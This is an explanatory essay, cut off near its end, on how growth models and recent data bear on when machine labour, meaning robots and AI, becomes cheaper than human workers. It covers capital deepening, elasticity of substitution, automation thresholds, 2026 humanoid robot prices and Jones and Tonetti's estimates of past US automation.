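# When growth models predict that machine labour becomes cheap and abundant

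## Growth models, capital deepening and doubling times

Economic growth theory is the study of why a country's output rises over decades, and why output per person in rich countries has kept rising for more than a century. Its main tool is the growth model, a handful of equations that link output to workers, capital (machines and buildings), and knowledge of how to use them. Economists built these models to explain past growth, but more recently some have used them to work out what would happen if machines took over work that people now do. They usually model machine labour, meaning work that robots or AI systems do in place of people, as a kind of capital.

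### The Solow model

Most of this literature starts from a model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published independently in 1956, Solow in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* and Swan in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation*. The model is built on a production function, Y = F(K, L), which gives the output Y that an economy can make in a year with a stock of capital K (machines, buildings, equipment) and L workers. Solow assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the workers make twice the output. He pointed out that this amounts to assuming that no scarce resource, such as land, limits output.

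People save a fixed fraction s of output and turn it into new capital. Meanwhile a fraction δ of the old capital wears out each year, so the stock changes by sY − δK. (Solow measured output after the replacement of worn-out capital, which is why δ does not appear in his own equations.)

The outcome then depends on how much extra capital adds to output when the number of workers stays the same. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) explains that workers eventually have as many machines as they can run, and another machine then adds very little. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

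Suppose that 100 workers with 100 machines make 100 units of output a year, and that output rises with the cube root of the number of machines. One unit of output makes one machine. People save 20% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year.

| Machines | Output | New machines per year | Machines worn out per year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15% |
| 200 | 126 | 25 | 10 | 7.6% |
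| 400 | 159 | 32 | 20 | 2.9% |
| 800 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Doubling output takes eight times as many machines. By then, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. A higher saving rate raises output but does not sustain growth. If people save 40% instead of 20%, the economy stops growing at a higher level, with about 2,260 machines and 283 units of output. A growing workforce does not keep output per worker rising either. Solow showed that capital per worker then settles at a constant level, which is lower the faster the workforce grows. Once it settles, total output grows at the same rate as the workforce, so output per worker stays constant.

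In Solow's model, only better technology can sustain the growth in output per worker seen in rich countries. Economists usually write this as Y = F(K, BL), where B is knowledge that makes each worker more productive. If B grows by 2% a year, the 100 workers in the example do the work of 200 after 35 years, and the economy can sustain 1,600 machines and an output of 400. Capital deepening, the growth of capital per worker, continues as long as B rises but would gradually stop if B stopped rising.

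### Substitution and the division of income

How fast the returns to capital diminish depends on how well machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models with AI, defines the elasticity as ε if firms use ε% more of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. At zero, firms use the inputs in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At infinity, the inputs are perfect substitutes and firms buy only the cheaper one. Economists call inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. The cube-root economy, which follows the Cobb-Douglas function Y = K^a × L^(1−a) with a equal to one third, has an elasticity of exactly one.

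The elasticity also governs the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital (the rest is the labour share). Under competition an input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. With a Cobb-Douglas function the capital share then always equals a, however many machines there are. With any other elasticity the share moves as capital piles up. Here is the same economy at three elasticities, starting each time from 100 machines, 100 units of output and a capital share of one third, with saving and wear as before:

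| Elasticity | Machines when growth stops | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 138 | 8% |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 67% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output could never pass 150 however many machines were added, because the number of workers would limit it. At an elasticity of 2, output has no upper limit, because an extra machine always adds at least a ninth of a unit. That is too little to sustain growth when people save 20%, but if they saved more than 45%, the stock of machines would grow indefinitely without new workers or new ideas. Solow worked out a case of this kind in 1956. An elasticity above one is therefore not enough for growth by accumulation alone; capital must also be productive enough, and saving high enough, for investment to keep exceeding depreciation.

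For most of the industrial era, economies have shown no sign of such a regime. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed that in capitalist countries output per worker and capital per worker grow steadily, while the rate of profit, the ratio of capital to output and the shares of income going to capital and labour show no long-run trend. Economists still treat these "Kaldor facts" as the minimum that a growth model has to reproduce. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) note in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* that Kaldor offered no systematic data for them, and check them against post-war figures for the United States and Britain. They find that the facts hold as a first approximation. US output per worker grew by 1.8% a year from 1947 to 2017, but the pace fell from 2.7% in the first twenty years to 1.1% in the last ten, and the US labour share has declined since 1990.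 In Britain the labour share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to about two thirds.

Steady shares do not prove that the elasticity is one. If technology raises each worker's effectiveness as fast as capital accumulates, the ratio of machines to effective workers stays constant, and so do the shares, whatever the elasticity. In the revised version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take today's elasticity to be no higher than one, and their central question is whether AI will raise it. If it does, and capital then grows on its own, neither the growth rate nor the shares will stay steady.

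### Where technology comes from

Solow took the growth of technology as given. Endogenous growth models are meant to explain long-run growth within the model, and three versions matter for machine labour.

The AK model is the simplest growth model without diminishing returns to capital. Output is a constant multiple of capital, Y = AK, and capital grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of output saved and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If A is 0.3 and δ is 5%, saving 20% of output gives growth of 1% a year and saving 40% gives 7%. A higher saving rate therefore raises growth permanently, which it cannot do in Solow's model. Sergio Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990) showed that growth can continue forever even if some inputs cannot be accumulated, as long as there is a "core" of capital goods whose production uses, directly or indirectly,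 nothing in fixed supply. Land, for example, can be essential for making consumer goods and only slow their growth. Because people were needed to build machines, Rebelo had to count human skill as capital. If machines could build machines without people, the AK equation would apply much more literally.

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, attributed growth to ideas, which are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive and then makes 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year with one factory and 100 workers. With a second factory and another 100 workers, it can make 4 trillion using the same design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a better drive, it could make 6 trillion, so doubling every input would triple output. In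 Romer's equation, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research, so a constant research effort yields constant growth forever and a larger one yields faster growth. This depends on each researcher's output of new ideas rising in proportion to the existing stock. Romer wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result" of the model.

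Jones (1995) pointed out that the link Romer assumed between the scale of research and the rate of growth did not fit the record of industrial economies, and proposed what economists now call semi-endogenous growth. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), the growth rate of ideas is R^λ × B^(−β), where R is the number of researchers, B is the stock of ideas, λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Romer's case is β = 0. If β is above zero, steady growth requires R^λ to rise as fast as B^β, so ideas grow at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Population growth eventually limits how fast that number can rise.

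The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for four decades, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones puts β at about 0.2 for chips, one of the milder cases, and about 3 for the US economy as a whole. At β = 3, with no duplication of effort, doubling the stock of ideas multiplies the number of researchers needed for the same percentage gain by eight.

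Jones cautions that these long-run forces take hold slowly. Population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from better schooling, a rising share of people in research and a better allocation of talent and other resources. None of these can continue without limit, so growth could well slow without a new source of researchers. AI is one candidate, because the supply of machine researchers would not depend on births.

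### Doubling times

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g doubles in 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. News reports and official statistics usually give growth from one year to the next, which is somewhat higher than the continuous rate for the same path.

| Growth from year to year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
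|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 26% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 69% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The difference between continuous and year-on-year growth rates hardly matters at 2%, but it does at higher rates. A *continuous* rate of 100% a year means a doubling every 8.3 months. Jones describes the doubling of chip density every two years as growth of 35% a year, which is the continuous rate; the year-on-year rate is 41%.

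US income per person has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present pace, and acknowledges that this is far faster than any growth on record.

### Cheap, abundant, or fast

The arrival of machine labour can refer to different events. One is when a task passes the cost threshold, meaning that a machine does it for less than a worker's wage. This can happen while hardly any such machines exist.

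Machine labour becomes abundant only when there are many machine workers, and building up that number takes time. Going from one machine worker per thousand people in the workforce to one per person takes ten doublings. This takes 350 years if the number of machine workers grows by 2% a year, 26 years at 30%, and ten years at 100%.

A speed-up in growth is a separate outcome because it concerns total output. Cheap and abundant machines need not cause one if production also needs something they cannot supply. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output would stay below 150 however many machines were added.

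In some models, these events happen at the same time. In one that Trammell and Korinek adapt from the economist Robin Hanson, robots are perfect substitutes for workers, and owners can instantly switch capital from ordinary equipment to robots. Growth therefore jumps as soon as robots become worth building. The events coincide because the model assumes instant conversion, so the result is not evidence that they would coincide in reality.

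All three also assume that machines can do the work, and most growth models take that ability as given. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, models AI as a rise in the elasticity of substitution, but he assumes the rise rather than deriving it. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make full automation profitable, provided that someone can build machines capable of all work "at some cost". Their model doesn't predict when engineers will be able to build such machines. Davidson's study kept this engineering question separate from the economic one. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had forecast when AI might become capable enough to transform the economy, and Davidson used growth theory to check whether economics gave any reason to dismiss her forecast.

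## When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

Engineers may be able to build a machine that does a job long before any firm wants to buy one. A prototype that costs millions of dollars a year to run will not replace a worker who earns $60,000 a year. In the growth model of Zeira (1998), *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, firms can save labour only by spending more on capital. They therefore mechanise only in countries productive enough to make it profitable, which widens the income gap between countries.

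### The choice for a single task

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give the simplest form of the rule. Either a worker or a machine can make one unit of a good. The machine costs k and wears out by the end of the period. The firm uses the machine if R × k ≤ w, where w is the wage and R is one plus the interest rate. The machine's cost includes interest because the firm has to buy it a period before it brings in any revenue.

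Real machines last longer, so a firm has to compare the wage with what the machine costs per year. At 5% interest, a $200,000 machine that loses a tenth of its value each year to wear costs its owner $30,000 a year. If it does the work of one person on $60,000 a year, it costs half the wage. If it did only half that work, the firm would need two machines, at $60,000 a year, and would have no reason to switch.

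Falling prices complicate this because, as Hanson (2001) pointed out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, they make buyers wait. Suppose the price of a new machine drops by 20% a year. After twelve months the machine in the example is worth $144,000 (the new price of $160,000, less a tenth for wear). Its owner has lost $56,000 in value and $10,000 in interest, and the total of $66,000 is more than the wage. The firm would do better to keep the worker for another year and then buy at $160,000, when a year of the machine's work will cost $52,800.

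Workers also use tools and buildings, which a machine may make unnecessary. Zeira (2005), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, allows for this. If the old method needs l workers and k of capital, and the machine costs m, the firm switches when

w/R ≥ (m − k)/l

The right-hand side is the extra capital needed to replace one worker. Cheap capital therefore encourages automation just as high wages do. In a related model, Daron Acemoglu of MIT finds that a higher saving rate leads to more automation and at first lowers wages.

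Mechanising one task can also raise wages for the work that people still do, because that work becomes more valuable as machines produce more of some goods. Higher wages then make it worthwhile to use machines that were previously too expensive for the next task. Zeira assumes that the cost of machines rises without limit towards the hardest jobs, such as engineer or chief executive, so whether mechanisation continues depends on how productive the economy is overall. It never starts in a very unproductive economy, and monopolies can stop it in others by holding wages down.

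In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones object that Zeira's original model implies that the growth rate and the capital share rise as automation proceeds, which conflicts with the Kaldor facts. This conflict is evidence against the model as an account of the whole economy, but not against its rule for when a single task is automated.

### Tractors and spinning machines

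The rule fits the history of the farm tractor well. American farmers took from about 1910 to 1960 to switch from horses to tractors, a well-known case of slow adoption. A simple growth model in which farmers use whichever method is cheaper reproduces the delay. Tractors were poor at first but kept improving. More importantly, farming with horses takes a lot of labour, and it stayed competitive until farm wages rose. In Zeira's inequality, the horses are part of k and the farmhands are l, so a higher wage favours the tractor even if the tractor's price does not change.

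The example of spinning in eighteenth-century Britain is more disputed. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2009 that high British wages were the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person spin many threads at once. Allen estimated that it paid for itself in Britain but would not have done so in France or India, where labour was cheaper relative to machines.

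Some critics of this calculation returned to records of what women earned by spinning at home and found the pay too low to support the argument. Others objected that Allen assumed spinners would use the jenny to work less rather than spin more, and that with full-time use it would have been profitable in France too. A theoretical objection is that high wages can also discourage mechanisation, because they make firms less profitable and leave fewer workers to operate new equipment.

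The tractor is better evidence than the spinning jenny that wages affect whether machines are adopted. The jenny shows that changing the assumed hours of use in a payback calculation can reverse the conclusion about whether a machine is worth buying.

### The threshold for a whole economy

Zeira's rule compares a wage with the cost of capital, but in a whole economy both depend on how much capital there is. Trammell and Korinek therefore express the threshold in terms of capital per worker, using the model adapted from Hanson in which owners can switch capital between equipment and robots. One unit of capital makes θ robots, each equal to one worker, so a robot costs 1/θ. Output is

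Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, z is the share of capital used as equipment, and α is capital's share of income before there are any robots. Robots simply add to the number of workers.

Start with no robots, so that z = 1. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output, and one more worker adds (1 − α)Y/L. Turning a unit of equipment into robots therefore gives up αY/K and gains θ(1 − α)Y/L. The gain is larger than the loss once

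K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

If α is one third, the last term is one half, and robots are worth buying once they cost less than twice the capital per worker. The factor is two because labour as a whole earns twice as much as capital, so one worker's pay equals the earnings on twice the capital per worker. An investor who can get a worker's earnings for less than that amount of capital will prefer a robot to more equipment.

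The United States produces a little over $30 trillion a year with about 160 million workers. Its buildings, equipment and software, including houses and public infrastructure, are worth very roughly $500,000 per worker, which puts the threshold at about $1 million per robot. Counting only the capital that businesses own, the figures are nearer $200,000 per worker and $400,000 per robot. The formula leaves out running costs and assumes that robots last as long as other capital. If they wore out in three years, the $1 million threshold would fall to about $300,000.

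Robots already sell for much less than any of these figures. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving puts the price of the child-sized G1, made by the Chinese firm Unitree, at around $13,500 in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The larger Kuavo robots, made by the Chinese firm Leju, sold for an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) in 2025, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). If these robots could match human workers, we would expect firms to be buying them by the million already.

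These robots are not equal to workers, and low speed is only a small part of the reason. Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the robot maker UBTech, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a person (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). At 40%, a $50,000 robot would cost $125,000 per worker replaced, which is still well below the threshold. But Tam's figure applies only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control, and someone has to change the robot's hand when the task changes. If a robot cannot do the rest of the job at any price, the firm still needs the worker. Nakamura and Zeira make a similar point that a self-driving car does only part of a taxi driver's job, which also includes dealing with passengers and collecting fares.

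Humanoids also fail too often. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, 2026) describes a training centre in southern China where people guide humanoids through simple tasks by remote control. A novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced one gets one in 50. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that the robots fail quickly on tasks they have not trained for. Rachel Tan of the Shenzhen Robotics Association says in cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer* that production managers judge robots by uptime and reliability, and that ordinary robot arms usually do better than humanoids on both. Denain and Rivière (2026) conclude in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that most humanoid sales are for research or marketing.

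Results are better on narrow tasks. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that the G2, made by the Chinese firm AgiBot, worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break, with a success rate of 99.9%. This is impressive, but it may not be reliable enough to leave the robot unattended. If the rate is per operation and each operation takes ten seconds, the robot fails about once every three hours.

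### Rising wages and falling costs

This threshold implies Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that rising wages will eventually make full automation profitable, even if robots never get cheaper or better. Technology and saving keep raising capital per worker, and wages rise with it, while a robot still costs 1/θ units of output. Capital per worker will therefore eventually reach the threshold, however high that cost is. Trammell and Korinek trace the link between high wages and automation at least to the historian John Habakkuk in 1962, and credit Hanson, among others, with applying it to machines that can do everything.

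Once a robot is cheaper than a worker, capital accumulation no longer raises wages. A firm can always buy a robot instead of hiring, so a worker cannot earn more than the firm would make by investing the robot's price elsewhere. Better technology can still raise wages, unless robots improve much faster than the rest of the economy.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose that a machine that can do a whole job costs $500,000 a year, the worker earns $60,000, and wages grow continuously at 1.5% a year. The wage has to rise a little more than eightfold to match the machine's cost, which takes about 141 years. If the machine also gets 20% cheaper each year, the wait falls to about nine years. The table includes other rates and a machine that starts out ten times as expensive.

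| Yearly fall in the machine's cost | Wait if it costs $500,000 a year now | Wait if it costs $5 million a year now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 141 years | 295 years |
| 5% | 32 years | 67 years |
| 10% | 18 years | 37 years |
| 20% | 9 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 6 years |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the machine's cost today moves the date by a century and a half if only wages change, but by only ten years if the machine gets 20% cheaper each year. For forecasts that matter to people now alive, the trend in machine costs is therefore much more important than the trend in wages. The 141 years may also be too short, because the calculation holds the machine's cost fixed while wages rise. If building and maintaining the machine takes a lot of skilled labour, its cost will rise too.

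In the simplest version of Hanson's model, computers do a limited range of work until their price falls so far that machines able to replace people become worth buying. If the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, output grows by 4.3% a year before that point and by 45% a year after it. If people keep a small set of jobs for themselves, worth 5% of output instead of 25%, output doubles every 27 months after that point instead of every 18.

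Nearly all of this jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling just after machines became cheaper than workers, the equation would give growth of about 4.3%, the same as before. To keep the estimate conservative, Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, so adding machine workers could not sustain growth by itself. He also assumed that new machines appear instantly.

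### Robot and AI prices in 2026

Humanoid robots have become much cheaper to buy. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 model from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300). ECNS reports that Noetix Robotics sells a small consumer humanoid for 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) and that Astribot's industrial T1 starts at 89,900 yuan (about $13,000).

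Prices overstate how much cheaper these robots have become to make. ECNS gives both figures for Unitree's humanoids, from the company's filings:

| | 2023 | First three quarters of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average selling price | 593,000 yuan | 167,000 yuan | −72% |
| Average production cost | 73,200 yuan | 62,200 yuan | −15% |

Lower production costs account for only 11,000 yuan of the 426,000-yuan fall in price. The rest came from a narrowing of the gap between price and production cost, which was very large in 2023, when Unitree sold very few humanoids.

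Some forecasts use learning curves, in which the cost of a product usually falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number made doubles. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes a fall of 20% per doubling, the figure for solar power, and cites a range of 5 to 40% across industries. At 20%, ten doublings would cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000. At 5%, they would cut it only to about $60,000.

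Unitree's sales allow a rough check of Todd's assumption. The company sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, more than 5,500 of them in 2025 alone, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its total output doubled about five times. With each doubling, its average price fell by about 22%, close to Todd's assumption, but its production cost fell by only about 3%. Both percentages are imprecise because the mix of models changed over the period. Still, a learning curve fitted to Unitree's prices would mostly reflect its shrinking profit margin.

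Slow learning may not matter much, because Unitree already makes a humanoid for about $9,000, less than Todd expected after a thousandfold increase in production. More capable robots, such as those with better hands, will probably cost more, but they would have to cost many times more before the hardware became the obstacle.

The AI that controls the robot is a separate cost. Todd puts it at up to $10 an hour at first, based on what OpenAI charged for o1, an old model. He assumes that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which would cut this to between one and two cents an hour after six years. At that rate, AI that costs $500,000 a year to do a job that pays $60,000 would become cheaper than the worker in less than two years.

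Binder observes that AI is already far cheaper than people at transcription, routine translation and writing short pieces of code. He adds that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls rapidly from year to year, though he gives no figures. He concludes that even if the first AI able to do all human cognitive work cost as much as people do, it would cost a fraction as much within a year. This is plausible, but the decline applies only to abilities that AI already has.

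### Can a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder also estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour would earn back its price after 1,000 hours of work, or six weeks if it runs around the clock.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on how many hours the robot works. A robot running nonstop works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time workers. Working 40 hours a week, the same robot would need 25 weeks. Most humanoids can work for only a few hours before their batteries run down, according to Génération-NT's *Robots humanoides*. UBTech's Walker S2 changes its own battery, and the research institute MERICS says this lets it operate almost continuously.

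A robot's speed and the supervision it needs also affect whether it is cheaper than a worker. The next table uses Binder's price and wage, but assumes that the robot works half as fast as a person (the top of UBTech's range) and needs human attendants who also earn $30 an hour.

| Robot's speed | Hours per week | Attendants | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a worker | 168 | None | 6 weeks |
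| Half | 168 | None | 12 weeks |
| Half | 40 | None | 50 weeks |
| Half | 40 | One for every four robots | 100 weeks |
| Half | Any | One for every two robots | Never |

Maintenance, electricity, computing and reorganising the work around the robots would all lengthen these payback times. Su expects the reorganisation to be expensive for most firms. If it cost another $30,000 per robot, every payback time would double.

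Even so, a machine that pays for itself in two years is a good investment for most factories. UBTech hopes its robots will reach 80% of human performance by 2027, and Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that this might be enough, since robots need no breaks or holidays. Supervision is the harder problem, because two half-speed robots do only one person's work. If each pair needs an attendant, the robots save nothing, however cheap they are. Binder avoids this problem by assuming that AI can do everything people do, so the six-week estimate applies to robots that nobody can buy yet.

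Such a short payback would not last once the robot existed. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, it would earn almost nine times its price every year. Firms would compete for robots until robot prices rose or wages fell. Denain and Rivière estimate that only about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, so robot prices would probably rise before wages fell.

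## What capital deepening and automation have done so far

For more than two centuries, machines have become cheaper than workers at one task after another. Combine harvesters replaced threshers, and software replaced most typists and travel agents. Yet income per person in the United States still grows at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Anyone who expects new machines to speed up growth has to explain why it stayed so steady through earlier automation.

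### Capital per worker since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use official accounts for US private business from 1950 to 2023. Their figures imply that output per unit of labour grew by about 2.2% a year. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional capital and labour cannot explain, contributed 1.2 percentage points, and capital deepening contributed the remaining point. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so capital per unit of labour must have grown by about 2.9% a year, reaching roughly eight times its 1950 level by 2023.

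On the same figures, capital grew slightly faster than output. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) finds instead that US private capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960. The results probably differ because the official productivity accounts weight each asset by what it costs to use for a year, so a computer that lasts four years counts for more than a warehouse of the same value.

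The capital share in US private business was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may explain a substantial part of the recent rise in such figures.

Equipment has become much cheaper. Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell estimated in 1997 that the quality-adjusted price of US equipment had fallen by about 3.2% a year relative to consumer goods since the 1950s. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in 2014 that the global price of investment goods, which include buildings, had fallen by about a quarter relative to consumer goods since 1975.

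Singapore accumulated capital much faster than the United States. In the economist Alwyn Young's 1995 growth accounts, its capital grew by 11.5% a year from 1966 to 1990, its labour by 5.7% and its output by 8.7%.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capital per unit of labour | 1950–2023 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| US capital relative to output (productivity accounts) | 1950–2023 | 0.7% | 100 years |
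| US capital relative to output (Nordhaus) | Since 1960 | Slightly negative | None |
| US capital share | 1950–2023 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| US equipment prices relative to consumer goods | 1954–1990 | −3.2% | Halves in 22 years |
| World investment-goods prices relative to consumer goods | 1975–2012 | −0.8% | Halves in 90 years |
| Singapore's capital per unit of labour | 1966–1990 | 5.8% | 12 years |
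| Singapore's capital relative to output | 1966–1990 | 2.8% | 25 years |

### Why growth did not run away

Singapore grew quickly by raising investment from about a tenth of output to around 40%, which a country can do only once. Young found that total factor productivity grew by only 0.2% a year. Chang-Tai Hsieh later put the figure about two percentage points higher, because returns on investment in Singapore had not fallen as far as Young's accounts implied. On either estimate, capital grew faster than the output that funded it, and economic growth has since slowed.

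Capital has diminishing returns in the United States too, as in Solow's model. With a capital share of 35%, 10% more capital per worker raises output per worker by only about 3.5%, so capital deepening eventually stops unless technology keeps improving.

Falling equipment prices raise growth because the same saving buys more machines. Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2023), in *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, attribute 30 to 40% of US growth before the 1980s to productivity gains in making capital goods, and more than 70% since 2000. The share rose partly because other sources of growth contributed less. Productivity in making intermediate inputs, the materials and services that firms buy from each other, has contributed nothing since 2000.

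Gaggl and colleagues trace this contrast to how easily firms can substitute one input for another. Producers of capital goods can shift their spending towards whatever improves fastest, such as software. But firms need intermediate inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so a growing share of spending on these inputs goes to the ones that improve most slowly, such as financial services. Nordhaus finds a weaker version of the second pattern among consumers. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets, which has reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

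Computers are the extreme case. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, a continuous rate that halves the cost every 16 months. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Firms use vastly more computing, but its price has fallen so fast that the share of US business income that pays for computers has dropped from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

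Jones suggests that growth might have fallen below 2% a year without electricity, semiconductors and the internet. If so, automation has contributed a lot to growth even though the rate has stayed steady, and AI could make a similar contribution without raising the rate.

### How easily capital has replaced labour

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines how soon a shortage of workers limits what additional machines can produce. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of it from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which they consider far too high. Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour certain results, inflates the average, as do comparisons between countries and leaving out the equation that describes how firms choose capital when its cost changes. Correcting for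 all three lowers the average to 0.3.

How much output can grow by adding machines depends heavily on whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.9. In the earlier example, 100 workers and 100 machines make 100 units of output, with a capital share of one third. Adding machines alone can never raise output above 119 units if the elasticity is 0.3, or above about 3,800 if it is 0.9.

Other recent estimates lie in between. Jones and Tonetti cite 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025) and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021). Nordhaus concludes that nobody can reliably distinguish the US figure from one. Most of the evidence points to a figure below one, but a few economists go higher. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated about 1.25, and Thomas Piketty has argued for 1.3 to 1.6. However, Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries where the price of investment goods fell at different rates, and Gechert and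 colleagues identify such comparisons as a source of overestimates.

If machines are poor substitutes for people, an eightfold rise in capital per worker should have cut the capital share sharply, as it did in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5. In the United States the share rose instead. Economists usually explain this by assuming that technology made each worker more effective. Jones and Tonetti propose, more specifically, that machines took over a growing share of tasks.

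### How much growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production requires many tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the scarcest ones limit total output. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the machine's productivity relative to a person's will have about doubled 19 years after the switch.

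Growth in total factor productivity then has two parts. The first is a baseline, which combines people getting better at their tasks with any improvement that affects the whole economy. The second is the amount by which machines improve faster than people, multiplied by the capital share. For US private business the figures are roughly

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The 1.2 and the 0.35 come from official statistics. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from the effectiveness of labour as a whole, which grew by 2.3% a year. Part of this growth came from machines taking over some tasks. The same number of people could then concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each, without getting better at any of them.

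The size of this effect depends on how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by 1.7% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, this decline raises the effectiveness of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. That is slightly more than the 2.3% observed, leaving −0.1 percentage points a year for the baseline.

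A baseline near zero is more plausible than it looks because the statistics already exclude gains from schooling. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, writes essays or inverts matrices much better than one in 1950 did.

They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks at which people are least productive. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic and chess are easy for machines, while walking and seeing, which people do without effort, are hard. If the assumption holds, machines improve at least 3.6 points faster.

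Jones and Tonetti work out what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks. The work machines already did would have kept getting cheaper, and the capital share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, so improvements in machines would have mattered less and less. By this calculation, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared.

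Individual industries would have lost less productivity growth. Stopping automation in 1987 would have removed about half of it in retail and software, 57% in motor vehicles and 20% in computers. These losses are smaller mainly because they had less time to build up. Farming would have lost only 28%, even though that calculation starts in 1950. Capital earns about two thirds of farm income, so capital's share would not have fallen to zero even in seventy years.

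### Asking ChatGPT how much was automated

No official series records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, they had the tool list 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle, then estimate how far firms had automated each task in a given year. They averaged the answers.

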